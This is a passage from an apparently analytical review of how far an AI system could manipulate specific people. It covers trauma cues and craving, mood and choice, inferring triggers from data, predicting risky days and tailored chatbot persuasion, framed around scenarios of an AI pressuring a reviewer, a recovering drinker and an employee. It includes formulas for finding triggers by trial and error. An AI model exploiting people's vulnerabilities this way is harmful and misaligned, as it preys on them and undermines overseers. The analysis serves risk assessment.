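Researchers study these reactions with script-driven imagery. The participant describes the event, researchers turn the account into a short script, and the participant later listens to it while instruments record heart rate, sweating and muscle tension. In 1987, Pitman and colleagues found that Vietnam veterans with PTSD reacted more strongly to scripts of their own combat experiences than veterans without it. In 1998, Keane and colleagues tested physical reactions to combat reminders, including personal scripts, in more than a thousand veterans. Using these reactions, they correctly classified about two-thirds of the men as having PTSD or never having had it. That is much better than chance,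 but it also means that many men with the disorder did not show the expected reaction, even to their own story.

Trauma reminders can also set off craving, which makes them relevant to scenario B. *When trauma triggers craving* (DeGrace, Smith and colleagues, 2026) pooled 32 studies of people who used alcohol or other drugs and had been through a trauma. Trauma cues produced more craving than either neutral cues or drug cues, by between 0.26 and 0.53 standard deviations depending on the comparison. If the result for drug cues holds up, a reminder of the operator's trauma could make him want a drink more than a picture of whisky would.

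Distress seems to explain the craving. Many people drink or take drugs to relieve bad feelings, and each time it works they learn to do it again. Murphy, Taylor and Elliott (2012), in *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence*, call this negative reinforcement, though they also cite studies of young adults that found no link between negative feelings and substance use. In DeGrace and colleagues' analysis, trauma cues raised negative feelings, and people with stronger negative feelings reported more craving. The experimenters controlled only the cues, so the evidence that distress causes craving is correlational.

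The severity of PTSD also seems to matter. *The Impact of Co-occurring Post-traumatic Stress Disorder and Substance Use Disorders on Craving*, a systematic review, describes two experiments in which people with worse PTSD symptoms reported more craving after hearing about their trauma. An average effect may therefore understate the risk to the most vulnerable people.

These experiments usually measured craving rather than drinking or drug use, in controlled settings and with the participants' help. For example, Romero-Sanchiz, Mahu and colleagues built personal cues for each of the 51 participants in *Craving and emotional responses to trauma and cannabis cues in trauma-exposed cannabis users*. An attacker who knew only that the operator had been in a car crash would not know which detail still distresses him.

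Avoiding reminders is a symptom of PTSD, so someone who comes across one on a screen is likely to close the page, which protects them from further cues and ends the attacker's access to them. In treatment, patients deliberately revisit the memory with a therapist, and most improve. Foa and colleagues reported in 2002 that PTSD symptoms temporarily worsened in about one in ten of 76 women who began this kind of therapy, but that these women eventually benefited as much as the others. This result doesn't suggest that reminders sent at random by a stranger, without a therapist's support, would be harmless.

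### What a mood does to choices

An attacker who makes someone miserable still has to get that person to act. *Sadness, but Not All Negative Emotions, Heightens Addictive Substance Use*, by Dorison, Wang and colleagues (2020), reports the experiments most relevant to scenario B. In its survey data on 10,685 Americans, sadness predicted smoking and relapse up to 20 years later, while other negative emotions did not do so reliably. In an experiment, smokers who watched a film clip about the loss of a life partner and wrote about a loss of their own reported more craving than those who watched a neutral or disgusting clip.

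In the last experiment, 158 smokers came to a laboratory after at least eight hours without a cigarette. Those in the sad group were more impatient to smoke and inhaled more smoke with each puff. As in Conklin and colleagues' pilot, the participants were current smokers who were about to smoke, so this is only weak evidence that sadness would make a former smoker start again.

In 2023, however, Dora and colleagues combined 69 studies in which more than 12,000 people had reported their everyday feelings and alcohol use day by day. People were no more likely to drink on days when they felt worse than usual, but were more likely to drink on days when they felt better. Daily averages could hide a brief spell of misery that led straight to a drink, and most of the participants were not in recovery. Still, if ordinary low moods often drove people to drink, this much data should have shown some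 sign of it.

Other emotions affect other choices, and not always in an attacker's favor. A 2020 meta-analysis by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute found that frightened people take fewer risks, with a correlation of about 0.2. An AI system that frightened the reviewer in scenario A would therefore probably make him less willing to approve a risky request. Sadness might make the employee in scenario C want comfort, but copying a file would not comfort her unless the chatbot made its affection depend on it. That emotional pressure could work without lowering her mood first.

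Some well-known findings about emotion and judgement have failed to replicate. In 2011, Eskine and colleagues reported that people judged moral offences more harshly after drinking something bitter, supposedly because it disgusted them. Eleven laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 1,100 people and found no such effect (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020). The evidence is better for emotions that are relevant to the choice, such as fear when the choice is risky.

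Moods can affect serious behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2011, Card and Dahl compared police reports with American football results. When a home team lost a game it had been expected to win, violence by men against their wives and girlfriends at home rose by about 10%. The result of a game is close to random after accounting for the betting odds, so the defeat probably caused the rise. A 10% rise across a country is terrible, but it would not help anyone predict what a particular fan would do that evening.

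### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. For one group of users, Facebook left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, some that contained negative words. For comparison groups, it left out a similar number of posts chosen at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

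| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 percentage points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 percentage points (d = 0.02) |

People who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand. The researchers argued that effects this small still matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they could change hundreds of thousands of posts a day.

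The experiment inferred mood from word counts, which are a crude measure. The software would count "not happy" as positive, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different, so the true effect on feelings could be larger or smaller. The manipulation was also mild and the same for everyone in a group, so the tiny average effect does not rule out a strong reaction in a few users. It does show that a feed can affect people much less than a laboratory study in which they watch a whole upsetting film and then report how they feel.

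Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. Facebook relied on users' acceptance of its terms, did not tell them about the experiment and gave them no way to opt out. Its data policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern, saying that the experiment may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

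The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended Facebook's decision to run an experiment, arguing that the company was already choosing which posts people saw and nobody knew how those choices affected them. This is a persuasive case for finding out, but it does not explain why Facebook could not have asked for volunteers.

Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 on more than 35,000 people who had agreed to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. Staying off the platform for six weeks rather than one improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. If giving up a whole platform makes so little difference on average, adding a few gloomy posts to someone's feed would probably make even less.

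Changing how much of one kind of content appears in a feed can still have a measurable effect. Also in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues described an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing people fewer or more posts that expressed hostility to political opponents moved their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and affected how angry and sad they felt. None of these experiments tailored the posts to an individual's history.

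### From a bad evening to an illness

Doctors diagnose a depressive episode only when symptoms have lasted most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. The moods in Kuijsters and colleagues' experiment began to fade within minutes. Nobody has shown that a series of brief sad moods leads to an episode, even in people who have been depressed before.

Much larger shocks can bring on depression. In a 1999 study of female twins, Kendler, Karkowski and Prescott found that the odds of depression starting were more than five times higher in a month with a stressful life event, such as a divorce or a serious illness. They estimated that about a third of this link was not causal, because people prone to depression are also more likely to end up in stressful situations. The remaining effect is still large, but it comes from events far more severe than hearing a sad song. An attacker able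 to wreck someone's marriage or career would not need to know that person's triggers.

Illness would also be a poor way to control the employee in scenario C. Depression usually causes exhaustion, poor concentration and loss of interest, so she might stop going to work. That could help an attacker who wants her absent, but not one who needs her to copy a file.

The lack of evidence does not prove safety. Ethics rules generally require researchers to obtain consent, limit the distress they cause and stop if a participant is struggling. Many mood studies also exclude people with mental illness. As a result, most of the evidence comes from healthy volunteers who felt sad for a few minutes, knew they were in a study and could leave. Researchers have not tested what happens when a lonely person with a history of depression hears discouraging things every evening for months from a chatbot she trusts,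 and no ethics board should approve that experiment.

Researchers could instead recruit people who have recovered from depression, remove distressing material from the feeds of half of them for a year, and count the relapses in each group. Fewer relapses in the protected group would be the first good evidence that what people see on a screen can contribute to a relapse.

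## Finding one person's triggers and the right moment

Cues and moods affect people differently depending on their history, so an attacker would want to know that history and choose a moment when the person is already close to giving in. The person might tell an AI system these things in conversation. The system could also infer a trait or an illness from what they write and browse, use data from their phone to predict when they are most at risk, or try different cues and observe how they respond.

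### What people say about themselves

Clinicians usually find a patient's triggers by asking. *Smartphone intervention to optimize medication assisted treatment outcomes for opioid use disorder*, the plan for a trial, describes an app that asks patients to name up to three places where they feel most at risk of using opioids again. When the phone comes within about 300 feet of one of these places, the app urges the patient to leave.

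Curtin (2025), in *Developing a ‘Smart’ Recovery Monitoring and Support System*, says that most people have only 10 to 30 people and places that they contact or visit at least twice a month. His team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison asks patients a few questions about each, such as whether they have drunk alcohol there or whether the person supports their recovery. The answers help his team interpret the data, because the same text message could come from a drinking companion or a supportive mother.

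Many people volunteer this kind of information to chatbots. The marketing researcher Jake Teeny says in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that the chatbot could prompt them to reveal more. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was more than a million people a week.

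Chatbots can also get people to reveal personal information in conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, 502 people talked to chatbots, some of which had hidden instructions to extract personal information. Those chatbots collected much more of it than the ordinary ones. Friendly, sympathetic conversation worked best and raised few worries about privacy.

Conversation is therefore the easiest way to learn the triggers of the employee in scenario C, who talks to her chatbot every evening. The operator in scenario B has no reason to confide in his attacker, so the attacker would need access to his conversations with someone or something else.

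### Inference from writing and browsing

In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict private facts about them. A common measure of such predictions is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random person with a trait gets a higher score than a random person without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.95 for telling African American users from white ones, but only 0.70 for whether someone drank alcohol and 0.65 for whether they used drugs.

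Illness is also hard to infer. In 2018, Eichstaedt and colleagues studied 683 hospital patients who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. They predicted depression with an AUC of 0.69, using only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis.

Language models have made it easier to infer people's traits, because nobody has to train a separate model for each one. Staab and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's first guess at facts such as a Reddit user's location, income or sex was right about 85% of the time. Personality is harder to infer. Also in 2024, Peters, Cerf and Matz compared a GPT-4 chatbot's ratings of people's personalities with the people's own ratings. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot had instructions to draw out relevant information, but 0.22 when it chatted more naturally. In 2025, Zhu, Jin and Coifman had several newer models rate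 personality from 555 interviews, and the highest correlation with people's own ratings was 0.27.

Even a perfect personality score would not identify a trigger. An attacker who knows the operator is anxious, or used to drink, still doesn't know which bar or which friend affects him. The operator may have written about this on an anonymous recovery forum, and such forums are becoming less anonymous. In 2026, Lermen and colleagues used language models to link pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them. In their best result, they found the right match for 68% of people, and 90% of the matches they made were correct.

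An attacker could also obtain records instead of inferring a person's triggers. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission said that Monument, an online alcohol treatment service, had disclosed the data of as many as 84,000 users to advertising platforms without their consent. A record that someone has signed up for alcohol treatment is much better evidence of a drinking problem than a guess based on Likes.

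### Why most people flagged may not be vulnerable

Suppose 5% of a company's 1,000 employees have a certain vulnerability. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 80% of those who have it and passes over 80% of those who don't. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 vulnerable employees, but also 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 people flagged, about 17%, are vulnerable.

If p is the share of people with the vulnerability, the general formula is:

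share of flagged people who have it = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

This detector is better than the one for depression. If the scores of people with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 64% each. At the same 5% prevalence, only about 8% of those flagged would have the condition.

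More evidence helps if it is independent. A second detector as good as the first would raise the 17% figure to about 46% for people flagged by both, and a third would raise it to about 77% for people flagged by all three. But two programs that read the same gloomy posts will tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

False alarms hardly matter to a fraudster, who can message all 230 people, but they are a problem for an attacker with a single target. If a flag from this detector is the only evidence that the operator has the vulnerability, there is a five in six chance that he doesn't have it.

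### Advertising aimed at moods

In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a confidential document that Facebook executives had prepared for an Australian bank. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could use posts, photos and other activity to work out when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". The document presented these as moments when they needed a confidence boost.

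Facebook called the article's premise misleading and said it did not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state. According to the company, an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, using anonymous, aggregated data, and nobody had used it to target adverts. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

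The dispute resumed in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. She said the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. She also said it could detect when a girl deleted a selfie, so that an advertiser could show her a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

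The document is good evidence that people at Facebook thought advertisers would value knowing when teenagers felt bad, but it isn't evidence that the company could accurately identify one teenager's mood or that an advert shown at such a moment sold more. Aggregated data could show when in the week teenagers tend to feel worse, and an advertiser could use that without knowing how any particular teenager felt.

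Other companies infer the mood of a page instead of a person. In 2018, the *New York Times* began selling advertising space beside articles that its software predicted would make readers feel particular emotions. Gambling companies have also used behavioural data to target their marketing, as RTM's case showed, but nobody has established how much that marketing affected his behaviour.

### Predicting a risky day

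Addiction researchers try to predict lapses, meaning single episodes of drinking or drug use by someone trying to abstain. They hope to send help in time to prevent the lapse.

In *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026) followed 151 people who had been sober for one to eight weeks. For up to three months, participants answered a short phone survey four times a day about drinking, craving, mood, stress and risky situations. Each morning they also rated how likely they were to drink in the coming week. The researchers trained models on data from some participants and tested them on data from others.

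Several projects have used similar methods. Curtin reported preliminary results for about 400 people recovering from opioid addiction, who answered a daily survey. *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages* describes an alcohol model that adds location to the surveys. A smaller opioid study, summarised in the Recovery Research Institute's *Artificial intelligence and smartphones for predicting opioid use outcomes*, tested each group of survey questions separately. *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery* (Wyant, Yu and Curtin, 2026) tried using records of calls and texts instead of surveys.

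| Data | People | Period predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four surveys a day, alcohol | 151 | Next 24 hours | 0.91 |
| Four surveys a day, alcohol | 151 | A 24-hour period starting two weeks later | 0.85 |
| Daily surveys and location, alcohol | 146 | Next day | Above 0.90 |
| One survey a day, opioids | About 400 | Next day | About 0.94 |
| Three surveys a day, opioids | 62 | Next day | 0.90 to 0.97 for the five best groups of questions |
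| Call and text records, alcohol | 144 | Next day | 0.59 |

These scores are high, but they overstate how well the models can pick the right day. The AUC compares days across people as well as within one person, so a model can score well by identifying who lapses often. In the study of phone records, a model that used only the initial questionnaires reached an AUC of 0.69 for next-day lapses, even though it gave each person the same risk every day because their answers never changed.

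Past drinking was the most important predictor in the survey models, and they were much worse at predicting a person's first lapse during the study, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.79. The first-lapse figure is the relevant one for the operator, who has been sober for months. In the small opioid study, the researchers counted every missed report as opioid use, so people who often skipped surveys would appear to use opioids often. A model could then score well partly by predicting who would skip the next survey.

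The best models also need people to answer questions about themselves honestly at least once a day, which the operator will not do for an attacker. Adding the call and text records to the initial questionnaires did not improve the predictions, even though the records came with more context than an attacker would normally have. Participants had said which contacts they drank with and which ones supported their recovery.

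Location data did little better in *Prediction of stress and drug craving ninety minutes in the future* (Epstein, Tyburski and colleagues, 2020). The researchers tracked 189 outpatients in treatment for opioid addiction and scored the places each had passed through in the previous five hours for visible signs of poverty, violence and drug activity. Their model's predictions of heroin craving eventually reached 93% accuracy, but always predicting no craving would have been about 89% accurate, because craving was present only about 11% of the time by then. The model predicted none of the cravings when trained only on other people's data, and fewer than half even with months of the patient's own data.

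Phone sensors may predict drinking better in people who drink regularly. *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)*, a 2025 review, describes a model that predicted binge drinking with about 95% accuracy. But here too, high accuracy is easy to reach if most days contain no binge. Drinking that follows a weekly routine is also easier to predict than the first drink after months without one.

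Suppose an attacker somehow had a model that predicted the operator's drinking as well as the survey model predicted first lapses, with an AUC of 0.78. The operator's risk of drinking on an average day is about 0.2%, using the relapse rates in the section on craving. If the model's scores follow bell curves and it flags only the 1% of days it rates riskiest, his risk on a flagged day would be about 2%. A cue with an odds ratio of 2.28 would raise that to about 5%. This is a serious danger to him, at more than twenty times his ordinary risk, but the attack would still fail about nineteen times out of twenty. The attacker would also have to wait about three months for each flagged day, and it might not be the day the attacker needs.

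### Does good timing change behaviour?

In just-in-time support, a phone detects or estimates that someone is at risk and sends help. This is close to a benign version of scenario B, so its trials offer some evidence of how effective good timing can be.

von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025), in *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being*, pooled 23 studies with 2,563 participants. People who received in-the-moment support did slightly better than comparison groups, by 0.15 standard deviations. The studies measured depression, anxiety and wellbeing, which tells us little about behaviour, and only eight of them adapted the support to the person's current state. The others used simpler rules, such as sending messages at fixed times.

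Trials of exercise prompts do measure behaviour. The 2026 review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* reports that prompts added 489 steps a day in one trial of people with heart disease and 1,327 in another, but a trial in the general population found no change. The benefit was smaller, or even negative, when the comparison group had a simple step-counting app, so some of the gain may come from having any app.

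The most encouraging result for smoking comes from Quit Sense, an app that learns where someone smokes and sends support when they return there. In *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* (Naughton, Hope and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 104 smokers offered the app had stopped for six months, compared with 3 of 105 who were only referred to a stop-smoking website. So few people quit that the true benefit is very uncertain, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the messages' timing from the effects of the app's other features.

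Separating them requires randomising the moments as well as the people. In 2019, Klasnja and colleagues did this with 44 adults over six weeks, deciding at random several times a day whether to send a suggestion to be active. A suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, though this could have been chance. The increase was 66% at the start of the study but faded over time. Repeated cues from an attacker might lose their effect in the same way.

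A similar smoking trial shows how hard detection can be. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) gave 38 smokers a chest strap and wrist sensors meant to recognise negative mood and smoking as they happened. Despite extensive testing beforehand, the system failed to detect either as planned, so the researchers could study only prompts sent at calmer moments or when people were not smoking. These prompts reduced negative feelings in the second week but not the first.

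*Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, a 2025 review, concludes that it is too early to say whether this kind of support works better than existing treatments. It cites a meta-analysis of 33 studies that found moderate to large effects, but says most of the studies were too small to be reliable.

An attacker would lack several of the researchers' advantages, including willing participants who wear sensors. But the researchers' results don't set an upper limit on the harm an attacker could do. Support often involves asking people to do something difficult, such as sit through a craving or go for a walk, whereas a picture of a drink encourages something the operator already partly wants to do. The picture could therefore be more effective than well-timed support, even if it is shown at a bad moment.

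### Trial and error on one person

An AI system that cannot infer someone's triggers could show that person different cues and measure the reactions. The difficulty is telling a real reaction from ordinary variation. To compare a cue with no cue, a common rule of thumb is:

number of trials in each condition ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the cue's effect divided by how much the person's reactions normally vary between occasions. The 16 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

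An attacker could accept weaker evidence than a scientific paper requires. Choosing the better of two cues 80% of the time takes only about 1.4/d² trials of each.

| Effect size d | Trials per condition to detect the effect | Trials per cue to pick the better one 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 142 |
| 0.35 | 131 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 |

At one trial a day, detecting an effect of 0.1 would take nearly nine years, while detecting an effect of 0.9 would take less than six weeks. So trial and error could find a strong trigger quickly but would be almost useless for the tiny effects that large replications found for behavioural primes. The multi-armed bandit algorithms in the dispute over clown attacks use something like the weaker standard, because they can favour whichever cue looks best so far. This makes them faster, but they would still need hundreds of trials to compare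 two very weak cues, and more to choose among fifty.

The table also assumes that the attacker can measure the reaction directly. A platform can measure how long the operator looks at a picture, but not his craving. If viewing time has a correlation of 0.3 with craving, and the picture affects viewing time only through craving, the measured effect is 0.3 times the real one, and the attacker needs about eleven times as many trials.

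An attacker could not feasibly learn a person's triggers by observing relapses. Detecting a rise in daily relapse risk from 0.2% to 0.45% would take about 8,000 days with the cue and 8,000 without it, or more than forty years. The operator would have relapsed or stopped reacting to the pictures long before then.

### Learning from similar people

A large platform does not have to start from nothing with each person. It can show a cue once to each of 1,600 people and a neutral picture to 1,600 others, and collect in an hour what might take years with one man. But the result is an average, and the effect on any individual has two parts:

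effect on one person = average effect on similar people + that person's difference from the average

More data from other people improves the attacker's estimate of the average reaction, but the average is a poor guide to any one person if people differ widely. If most former drinkers react to a glass of whisky, the attacker can expect an operator who used to drink to react too, with little or no data from him.

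Pooling is therefore much better at finding common triggers than unique ones. Suppose a song has an effect of d = 0.9 on one person in a thousand, because it was playing when something terrible happened to them, and no effect on anyone else. The average effect is d = 0.0009, and detecting it would take about 20 million trials in each condition. Even then, the attacker wouldn't know whom the song affects.

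Predictions based on other people also tend to be worse for anyone unlike them. In the survey study of alcohol lapses, only 20 of the 151 participants were Hispanic or not white, and the next-day AUC was 0.13 lower for them than for the others. Curtin says early results from the larger, more diverse opioid study look fairer.

An AI system could avoid part of this problem by learning general rules instead of a list of cues. For example, many former drinkers may react to reminders of the friend they drank with, even though each had a different friend. The survey models of Wyant and colleagues worked somewhat like this, applying patterns learned from one group to the answers of people outside that group. Learning such rules is the most plausible way for an AI system to find an unusual trigger without long experiments, but the system would still have to find out who the friend was from a conversation,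 a record or something the operator wrote.

### An adversary trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that learned from pooled data how to steer people's choices and then adapted to each person (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). They trained one neural network to imitate how people play a simple game, then trained a second, the adversary, to push the imitation's choices in a chosen direction. Training the adversary directly on people was not feasible, because it needed too many rounds and people respond too slowly. They then tested the trained adversary on real people.

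In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to place rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

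In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw a rarer one. The adversary decided when the rare shape appeared but received no information about the individual player. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was an investment game in which players chose how much money to entrust to the adversary, which then decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned generous amounts at first to build trust, then returned far less. It earned significantly more than a player who chose at random. Another version, trained to make the two sides' final earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

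These experiments are good evidence that an AI system can learn to steer people's choices without a psychologist telling it how. They also show how much the adversary depends on an accurate model of the person it is steering. In simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, an adversary trained on their model of human players steered 76% of that model's choices towards the target option. An adversary trained on a simple learning algorithm steered only 58% when tested on the same human model.

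The adversary also had far more control than the attacker in any of the three scenarios. It chose every reward or shape the players saw, and in two of the games it learned each player's response within moments. The players had almost nothing at stake and no reason to prefer one square to the other. None of the games involved a craving, a painful memory or a decision the player would later regret. The closest everyday equivalent is a game or gambling app that controls when its users win, which is very different from adding pictures to an operator's feed.

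## Whether tailoring a message to the person makes it more persuasive

Tailoring means adapting a message to what is known about the individual recipient, as an attacker could do after learning something about a person. How persuasive an AI system is and how much it gains from knowing the person are separate questions, though people who worry about persuasive chatbots often assume that tailoring is what makes them persuasive. A system could persuade many people with much the same arguments, and recent experiments suggest that this is mostly what happens.

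### How well chatbots persuade strangers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each model argued for a set position, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later.

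The researchers then varied the model, its instructions and its post-training (the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text).

| What changed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different post-training | 3.50 |
| A program that chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, used with two open models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
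| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

Most of the successful changes also led the models to make more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

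In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an overlapping team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research issues the debaters had chosen. The AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

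Speed explains much of this advantage. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts, though they would be expected to do better if persuasion came mainly from insight into the listener.

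The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later. Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. When a chatbot could instead argue only when its topic came up, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed anyone's mind.

Still, the 0.43 points in the table may understate how much knowing the person helps, because they measure only what advance information adds to whatever the chatbot learns during the conversation. Even a chatbot with no prior information can respond to what someone types. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Part of that gain may come from answering the person's actual objections, though a conversation also has room for more arguments.

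### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from advertising. In 2017, Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell reported on three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let them target personality directly, so they targeted users whose Likes are associated with a trait such as extraversion. In the largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, women were about 50% more likely to buy something after seeing an advert that matched their presumed personality than after one written for the opposite type.

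Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that this was not a properly randomised experiment. Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, even within the audience an advertiser has chosen. The women who saw the matching advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one in ways unrelated to personality. Matz and her colleagues replied that such differences were very unlikely to explain their results. The differences may not explain all of the results, but the objection is serious because nobody outside Facebook could check whom the software had selected.

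Even if taken at face value, the result would be little use against one person. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 women. Improving those odds by 50% is valuable to a shop, but it barely helps someone who needs a particular woman to buy. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes the campaigns as an impressive hint of what such targeting could do, but also points out that Matz's team never claimed that every individual can be targeted successfully.

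Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, told clients that it could use psychological profiles to move voters. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, through a personality quiz app. The firm worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, though its executives later said they had not used the personality profiles there. It closed in May 2018, two months after a former employee went to the press. The UK's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in its training data, and that some of its own staff had doubted them. There is no good evidence that the profiles changed an election.

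Somebody used to have to write a separate advert for each type of person, but language models can now do this. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, gave a model one-line prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". They asked people to compare adverts written for opposite personalities. In the larger of the two iPhone experiments, with 471 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards the extravert's advert by 0.29 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness had smaller effects, and agreeableness had none.

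*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) similarly found that people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the wording suited their own level of openness. Warnings don't seem to help much. When Matz and colleagues told some people that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities, the preference for matching adverts did not clearly change. A 2025 study, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reports the same problem.

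These experiments show that people can tell which advert suits them, but not that the advert changes what they do. The iPhone comparison also has the same weakness as the beauty campaign. If an extravert prefers the advert written for extraverts to the one written for introverts, the first may be unusually good for her or the second unusually bad. An attacker deciding whether tailoring is worth the effort needs to know how the matching advert compares with a good advert written for everybody.

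### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared tailored and untailored persuasion in short online debates with 900 people. Each participant was randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4. Half of the human opponents and half of the GPT-4 opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then measured whether participants had moved towards their opponent's side.

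| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement, compared with a human who had no data | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The last two rows both compare GPT-4 with a human, so they don't show how much more persuasive personal data made GPT-4. Directly comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data gives an increase of 48.7%, with a plausible range from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original paper called this difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in their *Author Correction* that the p-value had been miscalculated and was 0.07 rather than 0.04.

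The correction matters mainly because people have used this experiment as the most striking evidence that a chatbot becomes far more persuasive once it knows a few facts about someone. Its data are compatible with a large benefit or with none. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues deserves more weight because it was many times larger. In that study, the plausible range for the gain from personal information was 0.22 to 0.64 points, and the gain never exceeded one point under any of the three methods tried. The gain was less than a twentieth of the effect of an average conversation.

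GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage of the debates, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it did for models that could present many facts. Personal data may be more useful in a text message than in a long chat, which would matter to an attacker who has someone's attention only briefly.

As with priming, a small average could also hide a large effect on a few people, though nothing suggests that it did here.

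### The cost of getting someone wrong

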